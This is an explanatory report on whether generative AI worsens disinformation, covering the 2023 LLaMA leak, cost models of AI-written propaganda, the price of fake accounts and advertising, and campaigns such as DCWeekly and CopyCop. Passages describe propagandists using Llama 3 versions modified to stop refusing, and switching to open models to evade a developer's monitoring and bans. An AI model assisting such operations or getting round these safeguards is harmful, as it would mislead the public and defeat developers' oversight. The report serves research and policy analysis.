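# "The LLaMA is out of the bag": is disinformation bottlenecked on content creation?

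## March 2023: the LLaMA leak and the argument

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Misinformation is a wider term that also covers falsehoods people pass on in good faith. Political disinformation often spreads through influence operations, which are coordinated, usually covert efforts to change what a target public believes or does. These operations can also spread true stories under false names. They require both content creation (writing posts and making pictures) and distribution (getting that content in front of people through accounts, websites, advertising or a platform's recommendations).

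Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text at almost no cost. Whether that makes disinformation worse depends on whether writing was what held campaigns back. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that it was not in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), a post on their blog AI Snake Oil. They published it days after a powerful model had leaked beyond its developer's control.

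### The leak

Meta, Facebook's owner, announced its LLaMA language model in late February 2023. It came in several sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Only researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for a copy, which Meta granted case by case under a non-commercial licence intended in part to "prevent misuse", according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. On 3 March, a week after applications opened, a download link appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta did not deny the leak and sent takedown requests.

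Vice called the LLaMA leak the first of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. A smaller company, Stability AI, had a similar leak in 2022. According to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company began offering access through its own servers.

The leak in effect made LLaMA an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download and run its trained parameters, and Meta could not monitor or cut off their use. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, send their text to OpenAI's servers, where the company can log requests, refuse them or close an account. Programmers were soon modifying LLaMA and shrinking such models enough to run on a laptop, according to *Open-Source LLMs*, an article on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website. In June two US senators complained to Meta that anyone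 in the world could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office.

### Who had warned of mass-produced disinformation

The worry dated back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early model that could write coherent paragraphs, in four steps between February and November, smallest version first. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts, and it wanted time to study each version before publishing the next (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Meanwhile, OpenAI watched online forums with a history of organising disinformation. It found some talk of misuse, from people with a weak grasp of the technology, but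 no sign of anyone writing the code to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that this evidence was limited, because the state-backed groups with the most resources and motive to misuse the model were also the hardest to observe.

In January 2023, researchers at OpenAI, Georgetown University and Stanford University gave a much fuller warning in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, to draw in people who could not previously afford it, and to make campaigns larger and harder to detect. They also foresaw chatbots that would try to persuade people one at a time.

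Their argument about cost fits in one line. Let L<sub>h</sub> be the number of posts a person can write in an hour, L<sub>r</sub> the number of machine-written posts a person can review in an hour, and p the share of the machine's posts that are good enough to use. If running the model costs next to nothing, machine writing with human review is cheaper than human writing whenever

L<sub>r</sub> / L<sub>h</sub> > 1 / p.

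If one post in five is usable, the model saves time once a reviewer can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, a condition that is easy to meet. But this calculation covers only the writing, and Goldstein and colleagues noted that success also depends on "the ability to get the desired content in front of one's target". Two months before LLaMA leaked, they also pointed out that the strongest models were still private or behind company servers, and that a leak could change this.

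Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of language models, had been blunter in *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, published in December 2022. He wrote that Russian troll farms, which paid people to post under false identities, had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election, whereas a custom-trained language model now cost less than $500,000 to own outright. He expected the cost of disinformation to fall toward zero and thought society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". He didn't think the models' frequent errors would deter propagandists, since some of them care more about volume and confusion than about being believed. The price comparison is loose because a troll farm's budget also pays people to run the accounts, and a text generator does not replace all of them.

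### The argument

Narayanan and Kapoor first pointed out that models "only slightly less capable" than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been free to download for years. People had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented case "except for a research study".

Both halves of this need some qualification. The larger open-weight models were quite recent. Goldstein and colleagues date GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, to February 2022 and BLOOM, with 175 billion, to that July, so propagandists had had GPT-NeoX for about a year and BLOOM for about eight months. There had also been more than one trial. A researcher had trained a public model on 4chan posts and deployed it on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times in three days. A medical student had submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Medicaid in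 Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. In a third case, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics the legislators answered GPT-3's emails as often as the students', and on others slightly less often. None of these was a propaganda campaign. If anything, they support Narayanan and Kapoor, because they show that a single person could already do this, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for why propagandists apparently had not. The apparent lack of AI use by propagandists was also limited to text, since AI-generated profile pictures were already common in influence operations.

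Narayanan and Kapoor thought it unlikely that malicious use was going on unreported, because so much other misuse had come to light. Students cheated on homework. Machine-written submissions swamped a question-and-answer site and a science fiction magazine, the news site CNET published investment advice full of errors, and a university sent out condolences written by a chatbot after a shooting. They called this non-malicious misuse because the people responsible wanted to save time or make money, not to harm anyone. Marcus had cited what looks like one of the same incidents, the flood of ChatGPT answers on the programmers' site Stack Overflow, as the start of his tidal wave. The distinction matters for policy because keeping models closed does little about the misuse that was happening. OpenAI can train ChatGPT to refuse requests for misinformation, but it cannot stop students from asking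 for essays.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the wave had not come because the cost of producing lies is not the limiting factor in influence operations, a point they took from the philosopher Seth Lazar. If a campaign can already make more falsehoods than it can use, cheaper falsehoods add little to the result. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no figures for this and did not say what the limiting factor was. The post's subtitle rules out the cost of production, "which is already very low", but the claim that distribution is the bottleneck came only in June.

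They concluded from this that if the risk of malicious misuse is lower than people assume, that is an argument for open-sourcing language models (which this report calls releasing the weights). They took no position on whether developers should do so, since misuse is one consideration among several. But they warned against accepting "evidence-free claims of misuse" as grounds for secrecy, because the companies building the models profit from keeping them proprietary. They asked companies that host models to publish audits of abuse, and social media platforms to measure how much machine-written misinformation they carry.

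### The spam analogy and its correction

The post names a scarce resource only in its comparison with spam. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that the hard part for spammers is probably finding the tiny fraction of people who will fall for the scam, and that writing the emails is easy. They relied on a well-known paper by the computer scientist Cormac Herley.

In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley tries to explain why scammers tell such absurd stories. He treats the scammer's task as a classification problem. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes work, and a person who replies and never pays is a false positive. If one reply in a hundred leads to a payment, the scammer works through ninety-nine fruitless correspondences for each success. A ridiculous email reduces this waste because sensible people delete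 it and only gullible people answer. This matters more when victims are rarer. In Herley's model, a tenfold drop in their density can lead to a thousandfold drop in the number a scammer finds. On this theory, a language model that wrote more convincing opening emails would leave the scammer worse off.

Fieldwork contradicted the theory, at least as an account of Nigeria. Jenna Burrell, who according to Willamette Week spent months with scammers in the internet cafés of Accra, Ghana, told Narayanan and Kapoor that the paper rested on thought experiments. Herley assumes that scammers could leave Nigeria out of the story and collect the money through another country, but moving money from abroad is hard for them. His theory also implies that the stories should have become less plausible over time, but they became more plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor added her objections to the post and called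 them a compelling reason not to rely on Herley about scams from Nigeria. The copy on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, where Narayanan was then a visiting researcher, does not include this note.

The correction removes one of Lazar's supporting examples but doesn't change his point. Even if Herley's model is right, it fits awkwardly with a reassuring argument. In his account, the part of the scam that takes the most work is corresponding with people who never pay, and a chatbot could do that.

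### The exceptions and the test

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged the danger of conversation themselves, in a note on further reading at the end of the post. They wrote that personalised conversation, which can persuade far better than a single untargeted message, is "probably the biggest threat from LLMs" for both disinformation and fraud. This is a large exception to their argument. Lazar's point about the price of messages has no bearing on whether a chatbot can change minds that a leaflet would not. The note also cites work by Daniel Kang and others on getting around the content filters of closed models, so the danger is not limited to open ones.

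Narayanan and Kapoor added a second exception in an update, after the software engineer Grady Booch pointed to criminals experimenting with ChatGPT to write malware. They conceded that it would count against open-sourcing if such malware turned up in real attacks, or if open models made this misuse easier than ChatGPT already did. But they doubted that a lack of technical skill was holding cybercriminals back.

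They also said how they might turn out to be wrong. Now that LLaMA was available to anyone, if reports of malicious misuse stayed "conspicuously absent in the next few months", people should rethink the risk, meaning lower their estimate of it. Offering any test was unusual and creditable, but this one is rather soft, because they set no date and did not say how many reports would count the other way. The test also bears on only half of their argument. Propagandists might well adopt language models to save on wages and reach no more people than before, in which case reports of misuse would accumulate and Lazar would still be right.

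### The first objections

The test depends on outsiders noticing malicious use when it happens. Matthew Salganik, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, asked whether propagandists might be harder to spot than cheating students. He compared the problem to counting wildlife, where biologists give extra weight to their counts of elusive species. Narayanan replied that this was possible in theory but implausible, because classifiers, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a given text, "work fairly well." They are not very accurate on single texts, he wrote, but detection is much easier across many texts. He added that anyone who took the trouble to evade the classifiers might find it less work to write by hand.

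Three months later, he and Kapoor were more critical of classifiers. Kapoor and Narayanan's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023) calls them inaccurate and notes that OpenAI's own tool missed about three-quarters of AI-generated text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) had already reported in January that the tool caught 26% of machine-written texts in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

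The two statements are compatible in theory. If a share s of a large collection of posts is machine-written, the tool should flag a share of 0.26s + 0.09(1 − s) = 0.09 + 0.17s, and an analyst who knows the flagged share can solve for s. Given 500 long posts from one suspicious network, the tool would flag about 45 if people had written them all and about 130 if a machine had, so even a poor classifier can tell the two cases apart.

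The method needs stable error rates. If human posts on some platform set the tool off 10% of the time instead of 9%, the analyst would conclude that roughly 6% of the posts were machine-written when none were. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, which covers most social media posts, that it did much worse in languages other than English, and that editing could defeat it. This editing could be automated. Kapoor and Narayanan remarked in June 2023, about watermarks, that LLaMA could rephrase the output of a stronger model. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. Aggregate detection could therefore help to confirm a suspicion about a network that somebody had already found, but it was a weak reason for thinking that nobody had missed one, so Salganik had the stronger argument on this point.

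Another reader objected that if the cost of producing lies is not the limiting factor, as Lazar claimed, influence operations must already have reached their maximum scale or effectiveness, which the reader called absurd. Lazar's point doesn't require that assumption. It requires only that more text, with everything else unchanged, would add little, which can be true even of a campaign far below its potential.

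A better objection is that writing has sometimes been the weak point of disinformation operations. Goldstein and colleagues describe a fake news site run by Russian military intelligence whose invented journalists began to plagiarise one another, until an editor who had received one of their articles noticed and investigated. Operatives linked to another Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, then hired real freelance journalists, who looked into their employers and exposed them too. On social media, platforms have often caught networks of fake accounts because the accounts posted identical text. A language model supplies original articles and endless rewordings. For operations like these, cheaper writing would also make distribution cheaper, because accounts that escape detection for longer can reach more people.

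## 2023: the distribution claim and the costs behind it

In June 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan identified distribution as the limit that their March post had left open. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that getting misinformation into people's social media feeds costs far more than creating it, and that generative AI "does nothing to reduce this cost". In a summary on their blog, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they made the stronger claim that the bottleneck "has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it". They accepted that AI makes text, images and video much cheaper to produce, and that it may help propagandists write more naturally for readers in other countries.

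Their main example was a hoax from the previous month, in which someone posted an AI-generated image on Twitter with the false claim that the Pentagon had been bombed. The image was a poor fake, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and the local fire department soon debunked it. It still caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the hoaxer had not needed AI, since an old photograph of a bombing would have worked, and a digital artist could have made a better fake in ten minutes. The hoaxer did need the blue check mark, which Twitter had recently begun to sell and which made the account look like a news organisation. Several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers then shared the image.

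The example shows that reach decided the outcome, but not that reach was expensive. The hoaxer paid only for a check mark and had some luck with other people's retweets. Kapoor and Narayanan gave no prices for creating or distributing content.

They limited the claim to harms that need an audience. They thought AI did worsen the harm from fake pornographic images of real people and phone scams with cloned voices, which need almost no distribution. For disinformation, they called watermarks and AI detectors solutions to a "non-problem" and preferred to strengthen existing defences such as fact-checking. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had given similar advice, although its researchers were more worried. They found that GPT-3 could help people write disinformation at a much greater scale, and they recommended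 targeting the fake accounts that spread it because the text itself was too hard to tell from human writing.

A commenter under the blog summary objected that AI does more than cut costs, because it could tailor a message to each recipient and then keep talking to them. Narayanan and Kapoor had made an exception for such conversations in March, but the June essay's passage on disinformation omits that exception.

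### Demand for misinformation

Even free distribution would achieve little if few people wanted misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that how much misinformation people consume depends mostly on demand, not supply. More supply would matter only if misinformation were scarce or if many people were looking for it and failing to find it, and they saw no evidence of either. Misinformation is plentiful and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and they are distinguished by strong partisanship or distrust of institutions, not better access. Attention is also limited, so extra posts compete for the same viewing time.

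Simon, Altay and Mercier agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that the cost of reaching people "remains a bottleneck", but their own argument, which rests on people's lack of interest, is more pessimistic about propaganda's chances of working. A richer campaign can buy more reach, but it wastes its money if people aren't interested.

Their argument works best for misinformation that people seek out. An influence operation can also use advertising, for instance, to reach people who aren't looking for its message, and the message need not be false. Simon, Altay and Mercier calculated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable news to tip the overall balance, but a campaign aimed at one group of voters could do harm with a much smaller increase. They acknowledged that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive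 media, and they left out chatbots that befriend people before misleading them, which they considered too speculative to discuss.

### What a post costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gives the most detailed estimate of how much AI saves on writing. If a propagandist earns an hourly wage w and writes L short posts an hour, each post costs w/L. Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports on Russian troll farms. A post then costs between 6 cents and $1.91, and 44 cents on average.

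For machine drafts that a person checks, Musser's model adds wages and running costs to the condition that Goldstein and colleagues gave. Let a be the number of times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write a post (their L<sub>r</sub> / L<sub>h</sub>), IC the cost of running the model for one draft, and p, as before, the share of usable drafts. Each draft costs w/(aL) in wages plus IC, and the operation needs 1/p drafts for every post it publishes. AI with human review is therefore cheaper when

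(w/(aL) + IC) / p < w/L.

If IC is negligible, this reduces to the earlier condition, a > 1/p.

If writing a post by hand costs $0.44 in labor (w/L) and reviewing a draft is five times as fast (a = 5), each review costs 8.8 cents. Generating the draft adds 1 cent (IC). If 75% of drafts are usable (p), each usable post costs 9.8/0.75, or about 13 cents. That is about 70% less than writing by hand and saves some $3 million over 10 million posts. Musser's simulation, which drew the inputs at random from their ranges 10,000 times, also gave a saving of about $3 million, with a 95% interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. On average, using the model broke even once a quarter of its drafts were usable. That threshold could lie between 12% and 51%, mostly because nobody had measured the speedup (a) for propagandists and Musser borrowed values from studies of programmers.

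These are 2023 prices. OpenAI then charged $0.00006 for each token (a word or part of a word) from GPT-4, so a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent. Musser allowed for up to 2.4 cents in case an operation ran its own hardware. According to *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on campaigns that combine real volunteers with AI, the cost of generating thousands of distinct messages "becomes negligible" once the system exists. Setting IC to zero only lowers the cost of a post in the example from 13 cents to just under 12, and most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wage.

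Doing without the reviewer would save much more, nearly the whole 44 cents per post, or $4.4 million over 10 million posts. Musser thought most campaigns in 2023 would still want a person to check the output, except those that only meant to distract people and didn't care about quality. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested small models that an operation could run itself and concluded that fully automated production was within reach.

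Musser also asked what a developer gains by monitoring a closed model and banning propagandists. He assumed that each ban costs the propagandist $6.84 on average, for half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. If the only alternative is writing by hand, the developer has to catch about 4% of drafts before the propagandist gives up on the model. If an open model is available, the propagandist will switch to it once the expected penalty per draft exceeds the cost of a draft multiplied by the closed model's percentage advantage.

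Suppose that the open model produces usable posts 90% as often. The closed model's advantage is then about 11% of 9.8 cents, or 1.1 cents. The propagandist will switch to the open model if the developer catches more than about one draft in 600, so over 10 million posts monitoring can add at most about $145,000 to the propagandist's costs. Musser puts the maximum for such cases at under $250,000. Elsewhere he gives $740,000 for an even closer pair of models, but his own formula yields about $94,000 there. Either way, the propagandist keeps most of the $3 million saving. A leak like LLaMA's therefore matters to propagandists because it gives them an alternative when a company bans them, provided that the leaked model is nearly as good.

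### What reach costs

Musser's model covers only the cost of content. He noted that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts, but he did not estimate that cost. His observation supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about distribution. The price of distribution depends on whether a campaign is buying accounts, the appearance of popularity or the attention of real people.

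Fake accounts are cheap. Most platforms verify a new user's phone number by texting a code, and a grey market sells ways around this check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), a paper in Science, studied a year of prices from this market. Between July 2024 and July 2025, a verification cost on average $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. In Japan it cost $4.93, because of the price of SIM cards and rules on photo identification. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked only 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Even at the lower success rate, a thousand working accounts would cost about $1,240 at the average US price. These accounts have no followers, though,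 and platforms delete many of them. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports an experiment in late 2025 in which about half of the fake accounts the researchers had identified were gone after five weeks, up from 13% in the previous round.

Fake popularity is cheap too. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence buys fake engagement on harmless posts to test the platforms' defences. Bergmanis-Korāts and his colleagues there found that €10 bought 156,000 fake views on X, about 6 cents per thousand. An earlier study, cited by the University of Cambridge, found that the same sum bought about 200 fake comments, or 5 cents each. Comments cost several times more than views or likes because they take more labour, according to *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024), the previous edition of the NATO study.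 Language models can plainly make fake comments cheaper. But a fake view persuades nobody by itself. At best it makes a post look popular or misleads a platform into recommending it.

Reaching a chosen audience is the expensive part. A Yale University study uses an advertising price of $50 per thousand views. At that price, showing one post to a thousand people costs more than a hundred times as much as paying someone 44 cents to write it, so Kapoor and Narayanan's phrase "far higher" fits this case well.

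Advertising isn't always that expensive. The NATO team also ran advertisements from purchased fake accounts, and €130 bought 206,234 views, or about 63 cents per thousand. That is ten times the price of fake views on X but roughly one eightieth of the Yale figure. At that rate, showing a post to a thousand people costs little more than writing it by hand. The advertisements drew only about one like per thousand views, so the viewers seem to have had little interest in them. A campaign that needs voters in a particular American state would probably pay much more, because it would have to compete with other advertisers for them.

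Campaigns can also rent an audience that someone else has built. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews in Taiwan and India, describes content farms that attract followers and can then sell access to them. These audiences are valuable because they take time to build and are easy to lose. Indian influencers told the interviewers that getting caught in a deception could destroy the value of their accounts. But content farms attract followers by posting content, so the price of access partly covers the cost of earlier posts, and cheaper writing should lower that price.

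### What free content would change

Suppose that a campaign has a fixed budget B and that each post costs c to create and d to distribute. It can afford B/(c + d) posts. If content becomes free, it can afford B/d, which is (c + d)/d times as many. Writing s for content's share of the original cost, c/(c + d), the increase is

1 / (1 − s).

If content takes a tenth of the budget, free content raises output by at most 11%. If it takes half, output can double.

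The answer thus depends on the kind of campaign. One that pays 44 cents for a post and $50 to show it to a thousand chosen people spends under 1% of its money on writing (s), so a language model is almost useless to it. A troll farm that floods comment sections from 26-cent accounts, and gets a hundred posts out of each, spends over 99% on writing. According to the formula, a model would let it multiply its output more than a hundredfold, although platforms would presumably notice and people might not read the posts. The formula also assumes that distribution costs rise in proportion to output. A campaign that already has accounts and followers can add posts more cheaply, but they go to the same followers.

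A campaign can also spend its savings on reach. At $50 per thousand, the $3 million from Musser's example buys 60 million advertising views. Because content creation and distribution share a budget, money saved on one can pay for more of the other. Distribution is therefore a bottleneck in the strict sense only if money can't buy much more of it, either because platforms block the campaign's accounts and advertisements or because, as Simon, Altay and Mercier argued, people aren't interested.

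But few campaigns are large enough to save $3 million. In the data that Twitter released on covert campaigns between 2018 and 2021, Musser found only three countries with more than 10 million posts: Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. He thought this was a serious undercount. A campaign of 100,000 posts would save about $31,000, enough to buy about 620,000 views at the Yale price.

### The Internet Research Agency

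Other researchers argue that content was the constraint. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models will help with state propaganda, starts from the premise that the cost and speed of manual writing used to hold operations back. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) appears to offer striking evidence for this. It reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week with a team of 400 people at the height of its work on the 2016 US election. That is about two and a half items per person per week, which would make content very expensive.

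The comparison appears to divide one department's output by the whole agency's staff. In October 2017 the Russian news outlet RBC published an investigation of the agency. The American department posted more than 1,000 items a week in September 2016, according to Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked “Troll Factory”* (2017). It had at most 90 people, according to Nextgov's *Russia’s Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017). Dividing by the department's own staff gives about 11 items per person per week. That is still very slow, given that the agency reportedly expected its Twitter operators to post five or six times an hour. Either the count leaves out many small posts and comments, or most of the staff were doing something else.

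In *Prigozhin's propaganda team*, Poliakoff and Toepfl (2026) studied 350 CVs that former employees of the Internet Research Agency had posted on Russian job sites. Some had posed as ordinary citizens or journalists online and some had made images, but others had worked in advertising, monitoring and analysis, administration or technical support.

According to RBC's figures, the American operation cost about $2.3 million in all. The agency spent about $120,000 of that on promoting posts and $80,000 on supporting American activists, so buying an audience took about 9% of the total. Salaries came to about $1 million a year, or roughly $2 million over the two years. If all of the salary money paid for content, s was 0.87, and free content could have multiplied the department's output almost eightfold. If half of it did, the multiplier falls to about 1.8. Nobody has published the split, but on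 either assumption the agency spent several times more on making content than on buying an audience, which is the opposite of what the June essay would suggest.

The agency could do this because its posts attracted followers by themselves. RBC counted more than 6 million subscribers and, in the best week of October 2016, 70 million page views. Buying that many views through advertising at $50 per thousand would have cost $3.5 million, more than the whole American operation cost. Even the lowest-paid staff received bonuses that depended on how readers reacted, so the agency evidently saw its writing as a way to reach more people.

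It is less clear how much real attention this won. *Analysis of Strategy and Spread of Russia-sponsored Content in the US* (2018) found that on an average day in 2017, about one in 40,000 internet users in its data clicked on any of the agency's tweets, Facebook groups or links. Clicks are a narrower measure than views, and 2017 came after the election. Still, the agency was already publishing a lot of material, and most Americans ignored it.

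More posts of the same kind would probably not have helped the agency much, but better English might have. The agency already had software that reworded Russian text by swapping in synonyms, so it could vary its posts with little effort years before ChatGPT. But only 14% of the CVs that Poliakoff and Toepfl collected listed advanced English. People who could write convincingly as Americans were harder to find in St Petersburg, and a language model can do that writing.

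## From late 2023: influence campaigns adopt AI

On 20 September 2023, six months after LLaMA leaked, the Russian-backed website DCWeekly switched from copying other outlets' articles to rewriting them with an OpenAI model. The site posed as an American news outlet and listed invented journalists as staff. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it that December, nine months after Narayanan and Kapoor suggested watching for reports of malicious use. Preventing the LLaMA leak would not have stopped DCWeekly, because it used one of OpenAI's closed models.

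### DCWeekly before and after AI

Because the operators changed their method almost overnight, researchers could compare the site before and after. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a different paper from the study of Taiwan and India with the same title, analysed 22,889 articles that DCWeekly published between April and November 2023. Before the switch, the site copied stories word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Afterwards, the operators used the model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with a slant they chose. Some articles went online with the model's notes still attached, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump.

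Wack and colleagues found that after the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the gain.

They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. A statistical model estimated what share p<sub>i</sub> of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and they computed the article's entropy,

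H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>,

which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads over several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average describes how much each article mixes topics. A site that published every article on a different single topic would score zero. The change in sources is more convincing. The model could translate Russian articles and give mainstream American ones the slant they lacked, so the operators no longer depended on a few hyperpartisan sites.

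To find out whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 Americans on 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Reading an article from either period made people more likely to agree with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

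*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results from an earlier experiment with 8,221 Americans. Agreement with a propaganda claim was 24.4% among people who had read nothing about it, 43.5% among those who read an article by GPT-3, and 47.4% among those who read real Russian or Iranian propaganda. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended claim, and without them the gap between GPT-3 and the real propaganda was no longer statistically significant. Both studies gave the articles to people who had agreed to read them, so they tested persuasion but not distribution.

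AI may not explain all of DCWeekly's growth. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes inside the operation, and the Hamas attack on Israel, less than three weeks after the switch, gave every news site more to publish. They also had no data on how many people read the site, so nobody knows whether the extra articles attracted more readers. Producing articles had taken almost no effort even before the switch, since the operators pasted them in. Besides volume, AI gave the operators original wording and control over the slant, which helped the site pass for a real news outlet.

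DCWeekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. It was one of more than a dozen false stories that the operators had carefully written. Wack and colleagues think the site's ordinary articles served mainly to make these stories look like journalism.

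### CopyCop's empty newspapers

DCWeekly belonged to a network that researchers call CopyCop or Storm-1516. The security company Recorded Future attributes the network's sites to John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who has support from Russian military intelligence. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) describes 120 sites that the network registered within three days in May 2024. The operators filled them with rewritten news under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists. By early June the AI-written articles had received little or no amplification on social media, though the sites were then only a few weeks old.

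A year later the network was much larger. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the network set up more than 300 sites between January and September 2025. They included a fake fact-checking organisation that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had never used. But of 35 new sites for American readers, only six had carried the network's own false stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news. The operators separately prepared the stories that did spread, using forged documents, fake interviews with whistleblowers and deepfakes (AI-generated media that imitate real people). Pro-Russian influencers then promoted these stories.

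Most of this supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Machine-written articles found almost no audience by themselves, and the 29 idle sites suggest that the network had more sites than stories or influencers to use them. But AI made one part of distribution easier. A false story needs a site that looks like a newspaper, which requires a steady supply of ordinary news. With a model writing that news, the operators can prepare sites in bulk and replace those that researchers expose, as they did within months of the BBC's report.

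CopyCop also fits Musser's prediction that propagandists would use open models to escape a company's monitoring. Recorded Future names two versions of Meta's Llama 3, modified to stop refusing requests, as the likely source of the articles. There is good evidence that Dougan runs his own models. In January 2025 he told a Moscow audience that Western models were biased and mentioned an "uncensored" Llama, and he later showed a French television crew a program for running models locally. The evidence that he used these two versions is weaker, since Recorded Future picked them because they were popular and roughly matched a date revealed by model output in one article. The modified models may follow instructions less reliably, and their confused replies kept appearing in published articles.

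Researchers disagree about how much attention the network gets. Recorded Future says the network's promoted stories regularly get high organic engagement, meaning views, shares and comments from real users that nobody paid for. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the social media analysis company Graphika, calls engagement with CopyCop's posts minimal, but also cites a French government agency that found CopyCop's visibility very high. The two companies may be describing different material, since a few promoted stories can do well while thousands of filler articles go unread. Both companies sell monitoring of such campaigns and so have a commercial reason to stress the danger, which makes Graphika's low estimate more persuasive.

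### The 2024 elections

Kapoor and Narayanan checked their own prediction in December 2024, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED's list of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. In 39 they found no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. In each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. For instance, the person behind the phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice in New Hampshire could have hired an impersonator.

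They added that cheap fakes, deceptive media made without AI, were far more common. In the News Literacy Project's collection of misinformation about the US election, cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. One Indian video cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

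However, the 78 cases are a poor sample. The list contains only uses of AI that somebody noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in a footnote that many could be missing. Such lists also favour striking pictures and recordings of famous people. A site with thousands of rewritten articles would count as at most one case.

The cost estimates have a similar weakness, because they cover single items, while AI saves the most when a campaign makes many. Graphika's report describes a pro-China campaign called Shadow Play that had made more than 4,500 videos with AI voice-overs by 2023. At $300 each, they would have cost $1.35 million. The campaign's channels had 120 million views, but some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. At the price NATO's researchers paid for fake views on X, 120 million would cost less than €8,000, so the view count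 is weak evidence that real people were watching.

In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan repeated their claim about distribution but put more weight on demand, as Simon, Altay and Mercier had done in 2023. They argued that people look for claims that suit their worldview, and that a crude fake is good enough for someone who already agrees with it. They did not expect better AI to change this, but they accepted that the argument may apply best to close races in polarised countries, where both sides already reach voters equally well.

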